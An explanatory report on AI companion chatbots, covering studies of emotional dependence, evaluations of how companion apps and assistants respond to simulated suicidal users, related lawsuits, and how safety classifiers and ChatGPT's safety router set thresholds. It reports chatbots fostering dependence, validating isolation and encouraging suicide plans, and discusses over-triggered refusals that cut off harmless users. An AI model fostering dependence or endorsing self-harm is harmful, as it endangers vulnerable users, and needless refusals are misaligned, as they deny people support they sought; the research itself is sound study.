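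Among ChatGPT's behaviors, validating the user's feelings was the best predictor of choosing AI. The odds of choosing AI roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how often ChatGPT did this. Expressing affection and empathy were nearly as predictive, and expressing empathy was the best predictor of not choosing a human. Among users' behaviors, the best predictors were sharing problems, asking for support and disclosing feelings. ChatGPT asking for personal information was the only behavior that predicted neither choice.

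The evidence does not show that a less validating chatbot would draw fewer people away from their friends, because the researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them. Someone who is already warming to ChatGPT will tell it more problems, and a person who describes a problem will get more validation than one who asks about the weather. The researchers also tested each behavior separately, though the behaviors tend to occur together, so the twelve results may all reflect how emotional the conversations were.

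### The age of the model

The trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Validation and affection were associated with the shift towards AI, so a less warm model might produce a smaller shift. A more capable model might produce a larger shift by giving better advice or remembering more. The five-minute experiments provide some evidence that the results are not specific to GPT-4o, since the main findings were similar with Claude Opus 4.6. No one has repeated the month-long trial with a newer model. People who have used chatbots for years may also be less surprised by one.

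### The path-dependence argument

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues use the trial to support a larger claim, that emotional support from AI is "path-dependent". This means that earlier choices make some later choices more likely and others harder. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person has an emotional conversation with a chatbot, perhaps in the middle of a task, and it goes better than expected.
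2. The experience raises the person's opinion of chatbots as a source of support.
3. With that higher opinion, the person chooses a chatbot more often and other people less often.
4. The person therefore has less contact with others, and those relationships weaken.

A trusted colleague can displace other confidants in the same way, but Shi and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger with a chatbot because it is never tired or distracted, which makes human support seem like more trouble. Companies also have a financial reason to make chatbots agreeable and able to remember their users.

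The five-minute experiments support the first step well. People who talked to the AI rated its support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had predicted, whether they had wanted to talk to an AI or a human.

The evidence for the second step is less direct. People rated the partner they had just talked to, so a high rating shows that the conversation went well. A user could give that rating and still doubt that a later conversation about a more serious problem would go as well.

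Both kinds of study support the third step, but the results fit the argument less neatly than Shi and colleagues suggest. In the short experiments, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI chose an AI for their next emotional experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues treat this gap as evidence that talking to an AI redirects people towards AI. But readers can work out from the reported group sizes what each group had wanted beforehand.

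| Assigned partner | Wanted an AI before the conversation | Chose an AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Talking to an AI barely changed the overall share of people who chose an AI. Most of the gap came from people who had talked to a human and then became more willing to do so again. The wording of the human option changed slightly, from "another participant" in the first question to "a human stranger" in the second. If the new wording made that option less appealing, the results understate the shift towards humans.

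The change in people's fears may explain this pattern. Those who talked to a human rated their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected. Many people had chosen the AI to avoid being judged, and five minutes with a stranger gave them evidence that another person might not judge them. People's ratings of AI support rose by one point, but the number who chose it changed little, which casts some doubt on the link between better opinions and later choices. Preferences shifted towards AI in the month-long trial, but the analysis did not test whether a change in beliefs about AI explained the shift.

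The fourth step would matter most for people's lives, but it has the least support. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whom people said they would choose, not whom they actually turned to. People assigned to personal conversations became less likely to say they would take personal issues to a human, but the revised paper found no significant effect of the assigned topic on how much participants socialised with people.

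That could be because four weeks is too short, or because socialising is the wrong measure. A man might still see his brother every Sunday but stop telling him about his marriage. Longer surveys have not clearly linked social chatbot use to a weaker sense of connection either, but they did not track what people told their friends. To test the fourth step, researchers would need to regularly ask participants whom they had told about their most recent problem, and ideally ask their friends the same question.

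The argument also implies that going back to confiding in people gets harder over time. Neither the trial nor the shorter experiments followed people through repeated choices, so they can't show whether it does. One short conversation with a human stranger cut the share choosing AI by about 17 points, which suggests that preferences are still easy to change early on. Someone who has confided only in a chatbot for two years may be harder to persuade, and may also have fewer people to confide in.

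## How companions respond to people in crisis

A user in crisis may soon be in danger, mainly from suicide or self-harm, but also from psychosis or mania, which can make people lose touch with reality.

Sadness, venting and dark fiction can all sound like a crisis. A nurse who writes "I'll lose my mind if they change my shifts again" is venting, and a user whose character longs for death may be enjoying the story. A man who cries over his late father may only want company, or he may be considering suicide. A crisis differs in that there is evidence the real person may come to harm, such as a wish to die, an intention to act or a feeling that they can't stay safe.

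### From thoughts to plans

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) divides the growth of suicidal risk into five stages. The examples in the table are invented.

| Stage | What a user might write |
|---|---|
| None | "Long day. Tell me something funny." |
| Early signs | "I've stopped answering my friends. There's no point." |
| Suicidal thoughts | "I keep thinking about not being here any more." |
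| Planning | "I've decided when, and I've written to my sister." |
| Action | "I've already started." |

Many people have suicidal thoughts and never act on them. Liao and colleagues draw on psychological theories that treat the move from thoughts to planning as a change in kind, which calls for a different response. Someone with suicidal thoughts may mostly want to be heard, while someone with a plan may want practical information or approval for a decision they have already made. At that stage, a listener needs to ask whether the person is safe now and help them reach another human quickly.

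People do not always go through the stages in order, and some act without ever mentioning a plan, so a person who has not mentioned one may still be at risk.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
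|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used an automated system to look for the signs in real conversations. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

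OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the earlier percentages still held, about 1.35 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania.

The figures in the table are not counts of people in danger. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can greatly alter figures for such rare events, and that its system can't catch a useful share of real cases without some false alarms. The system also can't detect people who hide their intentions. One person can show several signs and be counted in more than one row, and heightened attachment is not in itself a crisis.

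### Companion apps and general assistants in a simulated crisis

Liao and colleagues tested how chatbots respond at two of the five stages, thoughts and planning. They compared Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose assistants, using the public versions available between May and July 2026. A language model played six people aged 13 to 68, each of whom had only suicidal thoughts in some conversations and a plan in others. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, and the researchers kept ten for each combination of chatbot, person and stage, for a total of 960.

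A second language model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviors, such as downplaying the danger, taking the place of professional care or encouraging a plan. A single reply could be counted for more than one behavior.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors | Average number per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17 |
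| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 16 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

The companion apps did much worse once the simulated user had a plan. Replika's average rose from 6.0 to 18.0 harmful behaviors per conversation, and the Best Friend's rose from 10.6 to 21.2. GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may react more strongly to explicit talk of suicide. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge found fewer problems with GPT-5.5 at the planning stage.

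A general-purpose assistant is not necessarily safer than a companion app. Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, far more than the companion apps did, but every one of its planning conversations contained at least five harmful behaviors. Without Grok, the assistants' average would fall from 5.0 harmful behaviors to about 2.7. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced at least one harmful behavior in nearly half of their conversations.

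The exact figures call for some caution. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the same company, and a judge may favour a related model. The six experts who validated the scoring system rated its definitions, not the judge's decisions about particular replies. The test also covered only two companion services, and one of the Character.AI characters was designed to be a bully. But the Best Friend character did slightly worse than the bully at the planning stage, so the bully's hostility does not explain the result.

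### When comfort is the wrong reply

Comfort and agreement suit most of what people say to a companion, such as "Goodnight, love", but not when a user is suicidal. In one of Liao and colleagues' conversations, a simulated widow told Replika that she was about to end her life, and it answered, "Rest when you're ready", which would have been a kind reply to an ordinary goodnight. In another conversation, Character.AI's Best Friend treated the widow's plan as fiction, narrating her preparations as scenes in a story and praising them.

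Juneja and Lomidze (2026) provide more evidence of this pattern in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They had a language model play nine people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, an eating disorder or the beliefs of incels, an online community of men who resent women for rejecting them. Each simulated user had a paid Replika account set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. After some introductory conversation, they went through scenarios such as social withdrawal, drinking to cope with trauma and risky sexual roleplay. This produced 1,674 pairs of messages and replies.

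A classifier built on GPT-5 labelled 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. Its labels matched human labels in 86.8% of the 250 pairs the researchers checked. It also labelled 90.9% of all replies as supportive or mirroring, meaning that Replika affirmed or echoed what the user had said.

All but two of the about 237 harmful replies in the paper's breakdown by type of user were supportive or mirroring (the total is slightly lower than the headline figure implies). Only one of the 79 replies that changed the subject or set a boundary was harmful. When a simulated user stated an intention to do something dangerous, 71.8% of Replika's supportive replies were harmful. Replika told one depressed user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A contented partner might take that as romantic exaggeration, but it encourages someone who is withdrawing from friends to withdraw further.

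Replika did well, however, in scenarios openly about suicide. The classifier rated none of its replies harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, and 6.2% harmful in the one about passive suicidal thoughts. It rated 46.9% harmful in the scenario about social withdrawal and 62.5% in each of two eating-disorder scenarios. Replika may respond better to familiar warning words than to dangers that sound like ordinary unhappiness or self-discipline.

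This seems to conflict with the results from Liao and colleagues, but the tests differed. Liao and colleagues included a separate planning stage, where Replika performed worst, and Juneja and Lomidze did not. Juneja and Lomidze also judged each reply only as harmful or not, whereas Liao and colleagues could count several problems in one reply. The percentages for suicidal thoughts also appear to rest on only about 32 replies per scenario, too few to show that Replika is safe. When Juneja and Lomidze repeated their test on Character.AI, 35.7% of replies were harmful, again mostly because they supported something dangerous.

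In the crisis-stage test, the general-purpose assistants listened without judgment more often than the companion apps did, about 11 times per conversation at the thoughts stage compared with 7. They also gave crisis resources or urged the user to get help in 82.9% of those conversations, compared with 5.4% for the companion apps. Since a chatbot can comfort someone and still direct them to help, warmth alone doesn't explain why the companion apps rarely did both. The test can't show whether their training, their instructions or some other feature of the product was responsible.

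### How replies change over several weeks

Simulated conversations are short, but people often talk to a companion for months. *When Chatbots Accommodate*, the study of donated and recorded chats described earlier, pairs each vulnerable message from a real user with the chatbot's reply. Chu and colleagues sorted the replies into seven kinds, including advice, warmth, follow-up questions and agreement with a belief. They used a statistical method called inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

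When users expressed distress that seemed to come from within, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika tended to ask follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant type of reply, probably because the data combined many different characters.

GPT-4.1 was the only chatbot studied over four weeks of repeated conversations. Its chance of responding to inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. Replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere became more common, by about four percentage points a week. Boundary-setting accounted for 55% of that increase and referrals for 37%, while very little came from challenging what the user had said.

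Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement. The fall in questions is worrying, because a question is often the only way to tell exhaustion from a wish to die. The rise in referrals is harder to judge, since sending a distressed person to a doctor may be right. Users did not express distress more or less often over the four weeks, but the team could not fully measure whether their distress deepened. The study did not measure what happened to users afterwards, and it covers vulnerability in general, not only crises.

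### Simulated teenagers

Teenagers may hint at a problem, refuse help or argue when a chatbot won't do what they ask. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how such behavior affects a chatbot's safety. Twelve clinicians helped develop the test, which contains 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. The team expanded these into 983 versions by varying how much the teenager reveals, whether they accept help and how they react to a refusal.

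A language model played a teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and another model scored the replies on 22 safety criteria. The chatbots were general models, not companion apps, and the researchers accessed them through developers' interfaces. In half of the conversations, the researchers first told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and instructed it to put safety first, encourage outside support and avoid emotional dependence.

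| Type of failure | Without the instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence or failing to address it | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Failing to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instructions worked best against behavior that they explicitly discouraged. It is simple to tell a chatbot not to flirt, but telling it to prioritize safety does not help much if it fails to recognize a vague remark as a warning. Chatbots failed to respond properly to self-harm close to 75% of the time, with or without the instructions.

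The saved reasoning that nine models generated before replying gives some clues about why replies failed. When the reasoning did not mention the risk, 66% of replies failed. The rate was 58% when it mentioned the risk but did not include a plan for every necessary step, and 14% when it included a plan for all of them. In the few cases where the reasoning mentioned a risk but deliberately left out a step, the usual reason was that the teenager had already refused help.

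The headline failure rates may overstate how often chatbots fail in a typical conversation, because Mock and colleagues counted a criterion as failed in a scenario if the chatbot failed it in any version. The judge also made mistakes. Its agreement with the majority of clinicians on whether a chatbot had met a criterion that applied was 0.66, where 1 is perfect, based on only 58 decisions. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded like them.

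### After the user refuses help

People in crisis often turn down help, so a chatbot's second and third replies matter as much as its first. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested how 17 general-purpose chatbots from eight companies respond when users decline help (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). The 2,550 scripted conversations opened with statements about suicide that ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user refused, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

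Almost all first replies (99.7%) recommended outside help, but the chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

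The chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation between persistence and this behavior was −0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. When one user refused a crisis line, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." A devoted companion would say this, and it accepts the role the user has just offered, but it may also make calling someone else seem less necessary.

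But whether a model keeps repeating its recommendation is an incomplete measure of safety. In the same reply, Claude Opus 5 also asked whether the user was safe, and the four Claude models did this in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its recommendation but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. A person who has refused a crisis line nine times may not find a tenth suggestion useful and could stop talking.

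A better response might be to ask why the person is refusing help. They may worry about the cost, fear that the police will come, or have had a bad experience with a crisis line. Suicide prevention training teaches laypeople to ask about such obstacles and help the person overcome them. Of the 8,818 replies that urged users to get help after a refusal, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. Nobody has yet tested whether asking leads more chatbot users to seek help.

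The severity of the first statement made less difference than it should have. After a statement of intent, the chatbots continued through an average of only 1.26 more refusals than after a passive wish to be dead. However, the odds that they would raise the subject again during the conversation about medieval history were ten times as high. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and safety systems that a consumer app may add. They did not test Replika or Character.AI, so the results can't show how companion apps handle a refusal.

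### People who credit a chatbot with helping them

Some people, like the woman whose partner was the chatbot Alaric, say a companion helped them survive. The best-known evidence is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), in which Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) reported that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

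These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, because people who got through a crisis can usually say what they were doing at the time, and a chatbot may have been the only listener available. But suicidal thoughts often pass by themselves, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many students would have recovered without Replika. It also could not include anyone who had died. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since Replika then relied partly on GPT-3, a much less capable model than those behind current chatbots.

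The students' reports are compatible with the poor results in simulated tests. A warm reply may help a lonely person with passing thoughts of suicide but encourage someone with a plan to carry it out. The tests also measure only what a chatbot writes, so they can't show whether a reply that broke the rules would have harmed a real person, or whether a faultless referral would have helped.

### Lawsuits over deaths

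Several families allege that chatbots contributed to their relatives' deaths. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a court-record review published by an app maker.

The first prominent case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred all her claims. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.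 The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. The parties later settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a trial.

Newer cases concern ChatGPT. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports a mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced further suits in October, including one alleging that OpenAI's negligence caused the death of a 15-year-old.

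That same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. The states mainly allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Among other harms, they allege that ChatGPT promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it. They also cite its flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. In its February statement, made before these suits, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment on the mental health cases then before the courts, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

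A complaint gives only one side's account. Because suicide rarely has a single cause, even a chat log full of terrible replies would not prove that the person would have lived without them. But the logs could show how a chatbot answered a real person over the weeks or months before a death, which simulations can't. The Garcia case settled before such evidence could be examined at trial, but the suits against OpenAI may still bring it into court.

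## Why one safety threshold treats these kinds of talk differently

Chatbot companies can't have people read every message, so they use safety classifiers, which are programs that score a message or conversation for signs of danger. When a score is above a threshold the company has set, the system intervenes, for example by showing a crisis line, refusing to continue or passing the message to a more cautious model.

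Suppose a classifier scores messages for risk from 0 to 100, and the system intervenes when a score reaches the threshold of 70. "Fix this formula" might score 2, "I'd die without you, goodnight" 74, and "I don't think I can keep myself safe tonight" 96. The system would respond to both of the last two messages, although the affectionate user is probably in no danger. Raising the threshold to 80 would leave that user alone, but the system would then miss anyone in real danger whose message scored 75.

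A false alarm is an intervention where there was no danger, and a miss is a danger that drew no intervention. Recall is the share of dangers that the system catches, and precision is the share of its interventions that respond to a real danger. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of messages of a given kind that are dangerous. If almost every message is safe, even a tiny false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are dangers to catch.

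OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test that catches 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, if a classifier caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about 4% of the messages it flagged would actually show those signs.

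### An example with a million messages

The figures in this example are invented. Users send a chatbot a million messages, of which 600,000 are commands, 390,000 are affectionate and 10,000 express distress. The sender is in danger in 1 of every 100,000 commands, 1 of every 2,000 affectionate messages and 1 of every 10 distressed ones.

The system applies one threshold to commands, affectionate messages and distressed messages, and it catches 90% of the dangerous ones in each group. It wrongly flags 0.1% of safe commands, 2% of safe affectionate messages and 20% of safe distressed ones. These rates differ because people rarely write "die" or "need you" in a command, but often do when they are in love or upset.

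| Kind of talk | Messages | Dangers | Dangers caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | False alarms per danger caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 600,000 | 6 | 5.4 | 600 | 0.9% | 111 |
| Affection | 390,000 | 195 | 175.5 | 7,796 | 2.2% | 44 |
| Distress | 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,800 | 33% | 2 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,201 | 1,080.9 | 10,196 | 9.6% | 9 |

Affectionate messages make up 39% of all messages but 76% of the false alarms. Someone who sends a companion 50 affectionate messages a day would set off about one false alarm a day, while someone who sends 50 commands a day would set off about one every three weeks. The overall precision of 9.6% is a poor estimate of the precision for any of the three kinds.

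### When an intervention is worth it

A company can choose a threshold by comparing the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a message's sender is in danger, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If the system intervenes, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Intervening is better when

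*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the system should intervene whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, even though most of those interventions could be false alarms.

This calculation assumes that intervening always prevents the harm, which it won't if the user refuses help. If an intervention works only one time in ten, it prevents a tenth as much harm on average, and the threshold in this example rises from 1% to about 9%.

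The formula doesn't depend on the kind of talk, so one threshold is right for commands, affection and distress if two conditions hold. First, the scores must be true probabilities for each kind, so that one in a hundred messages with a score of 1% is dangerous. Second, the ratio between the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm must be the same for each kind, though a miss can be far more harmful.

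Low precision alone is therefore a weak objection to a single threshold. In the example, nearly 98% of the flags on affectionate messages are wrong, which is 44 false alarms for each danger caught. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, those flags are still worth having.

There is a good argument against a single threshold only if the same score means different things in different kinds of talk, mistakes have worse consequences in some kinds than in others, or the harm lies in a pattern that can't be seen in any single message.

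### Does a score mean the same thing in every kind of talk?

In the invented example, the scores can't be true probabilities. Of the commands the system flags, 0.9% are dangerous, but it leaves alone 7,300 distressed messages, of which 100, or 1.4%, are dangerous. If the scores were true probabilities, every message above the threshold would be more likely to be dangerous than every message below it.

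If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company would do better to ignore the flags on commands and intervene on every distressed message. This would reduce the total harm from its mistakes by about an eighth and change nothing for affectionate users.

Real classifiers could easily have this problem. One that has learned to associate the word "die" with danger may give the same score to a vampire's line of dialogue, a declaration of love and a suicidal message. To check, a company would collect messages with the same score from each kind of talk and compare how many of the senders were in danger. This is difficult because the company rarely learns what happened to them.

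If the same score turns out to mean different levels of risk in different kinds of message, the company can correct for this. Suppose a score of 74 means a 1 in 500 chance of danger in affectionate messages and a 1 in 20 chance in distressed ones. The company can convert the scores to probabilities and use one threshold, or keep the scores and set a separate threshold for each kind of message. Both methods have the same effect, and both require the system to identify the kind of message.

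### ChatGPT's rerouting of emotional messages

The best-known dispute over how a safety system treats affection began in September 2025. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detected "signs of acute distress", would soon be sent to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, and OpenAI said it was making the change because they followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

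Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models during ordinary emotional conversations. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI was testing a system that might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the system worked message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress and could include a wedding speech.

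Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that many paying users were angry. They could not turn the system off, and it was often unclear when a switch had happened. Nield compared their complaint to having to watch television with parental controls on when there are no children in the house.

The complaints continued when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its next model, GPT-5.1. The Decoder reported that the thread drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. People said that ChatGPT had switched models after they complained about work, used harmless romantic language or described violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. One commenter accused OpenAI of discriminating against "mentally ill & neurodivergent users" who wanted to vent safely. The Decoder points out that these commenters were unusually engaged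 with the product. People who never noticed a switch had no reason to complain about one.

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user named Lex (2025) tried to isolate the effect of affection by comparing two similar requests for a summary. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, the model Lex had selected. "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which added praise and the name Lex had given the chatbot, went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety".

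The comparison is a good idea, but it is weak evidence because it uses only one pair of messages, from a set of 48 exchanges by one pseudonymous user. Another chatbot, DeepSeek, analysed the data. The two requests also came at different points in a conversation, so something earlier could have caused the switch. Lex calls the evidence "irrefutable" and argues that OpenAI may have broken consumer law, but these are strong claims to base on so few messages. However, Lex published the raw data, and The Decoder reported that other users had found similar results. A proper test would send many such pairs in new conversations, in random order, and count how often each version led to a switch.

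Even a convincing result would not prove that the router was making mistakes. Affectionate users could be in danger more often than people who only want a summary, as they are in the invented example. OpenAI may also have wanted the router to catch signs of attachment as well as distress. The following month, it added emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests, alongside suicide, self-harm and other mental health emergencies. If the router was looking for attachment, switching models after "That's amazing, Nexus" may have been deliberate, though that message would still be a very weak sign of unhealthy attachment.

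OpenAI did not explain in its statements how the router made its decisions, so they don't establish whether it used one threshold for everything. The episode does show how a system that watches for "emotional topics" can affect companionship use far more than task use, since companionship users talk about emotion a lot.

OpenAI withdrew the router from most users within a few months. The Decoder reported that in December 2025 the company ended automatic switching for people on the free and $5 plans, including those in distress. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. A source told WIRED that slow answers from reasoning models had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. OpenAI defended removing the safety feature by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept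 the router.

In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from ChatGPT. Many of the complaints had come from users who chose GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and received answers from another model.

### Do mistakes cost the same in every kind of talk?

The harm from missing a real crisis probably doesn't depend much on how someone was talking, since a death is as terrible after a joke as after a plea for help. The harm from a false alarm is more likely to vary. A programmer who asks about "killing a child process", a routine computing term, will probably laugh at being given a crisis line. The same reply may make a woman who has just told her companion that she loves it feel rejected, and someone describing an assault may feel that even a machine can't bear to listen.

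Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this last kind of injury "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm". They argue that a sudden refusal can feel like abandonment, especially to people with no one else to confide in, and may discourage them from seeking help again. Their main example is a social media user who described "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation. The paper is theoretical and contains no new data, but if they are right, false alarms also lead to misses, because people who expect an interruption will stop mentioning what triggers it.

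In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about chatbot refusals, then interviewed 16 of them. They counted replies that change the subject or redirect the user as refusals, along with a flat "I can't help with that". Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

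Survey participants read descriptions of refusals and rated their psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as the midpoint. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07. Across both groups, ratings averaged 3.49 for the first few hours after a refusal and 4.07 for the longer term, so participants expected a refusal to hurt a little at first and have no clear effect later.

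These averages are milder than Ni and Yang's account suggests, even though most of the scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts about bad experiences. But users disagreed strongly, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.92 points. The ratings are also opinions about short descriptions, and the study did not measure whether a refusal left anyone worse off.

The interviews help explain why opinions vary so much. Tang and colleagues found that users experience a refusal in five stages: what they expected beforehand, what triggered the refusal, how the chatbot worded it, what help it offered instead and what happened afterwards. Someone who expected a confidant and received a stock reply may mind far more than someone who knew the chatbot's limits and received a kind explanation and a useful phone number. The harm of a false alarm therefore depends on the user's expectations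 and the wording, as well as on the kind of talk.

A false alarm can be useful, because a man who is miserable but not suicidal may be glad to learn that a helpline will take his call. Experts also disagree about what a good response is. OpenAI reports that when it asked clinicians whether particular ChatGPT responses to people in distress were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

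The harm from a false alarm probably depends more on the type of intervention than on the kind of talk. The next table assumes that a miss does 1,000 units of harm and that every intervention works. The harm figures are again invented.

| Intervention | Cost of a false alarm | Intervene when the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a crisis line under a normal reply | 1 | 0.1% |
| Refusing to continue | 10 | 1% |
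| Alerting a relative | 100 | 9% |

Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They call it "intervention harm" when a system wrongly interrupts a relationship the user finds supportive. In their view, companies should require stronger evidence for more intrusive interventions and should never make a drastic one based on an automated score alone.

OpenAI already does this for its most intrusive alerts. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name someone for the company to notify if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. When the automated system detects a possible risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained reviewers then look at the situation. The contact gets a message only if the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, and the message is short and leaves out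 details of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may still not match what the user is going through. Munmun De Choudhury, who co-wrote the study by Nguyen and colleagues, sits on OpenAI's expert council and praised the feature in the announcement.

Human review reduces false alarms, but when a system flags many harmless messages, reviewers take longer to reach messages from people who may be in danger. If a system flagged only one in 10,000 of the 2.5 billion messages that people reportedly send ChatGPT each day, reviewers would have 250,000 to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

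### Harm that no single message shows

A message such as "You're the only good part of my day" is more worrying if someone sends it every night than if they send it once. A system that scores each message separately will give the ninetieth message the same score as the first. Lowering the threshold would only add false alarms for everyone who says it once.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether software could detect the building blocks of such a pattern, the 14 behaviors in their study of donated Replika and Character.AI chats. Each detector was a prompt asking a language model whether one message showed one behavior. The team used three openly available models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, because it could run them without sending intimate conversations to an outside company.

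For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at least one version of the detector performed satisfactorily. The main requirement was an F1 score of at least 0.70. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. The detectors failed completely on the other two behaviors, compulsive return and having no need for others, which were the rarest in the data and are among the clearest signs of overreliance. Of the 12, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion was the hardest to detect, with an F1 score of 0.70.

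These results are probably better than a company would get in practice. The team tried 24 combinations of models and prompts for each behavior and reported the best, which favours lucky results when there are few examples. The detectors could also use up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a system that has to respond immediately wouldn't have.

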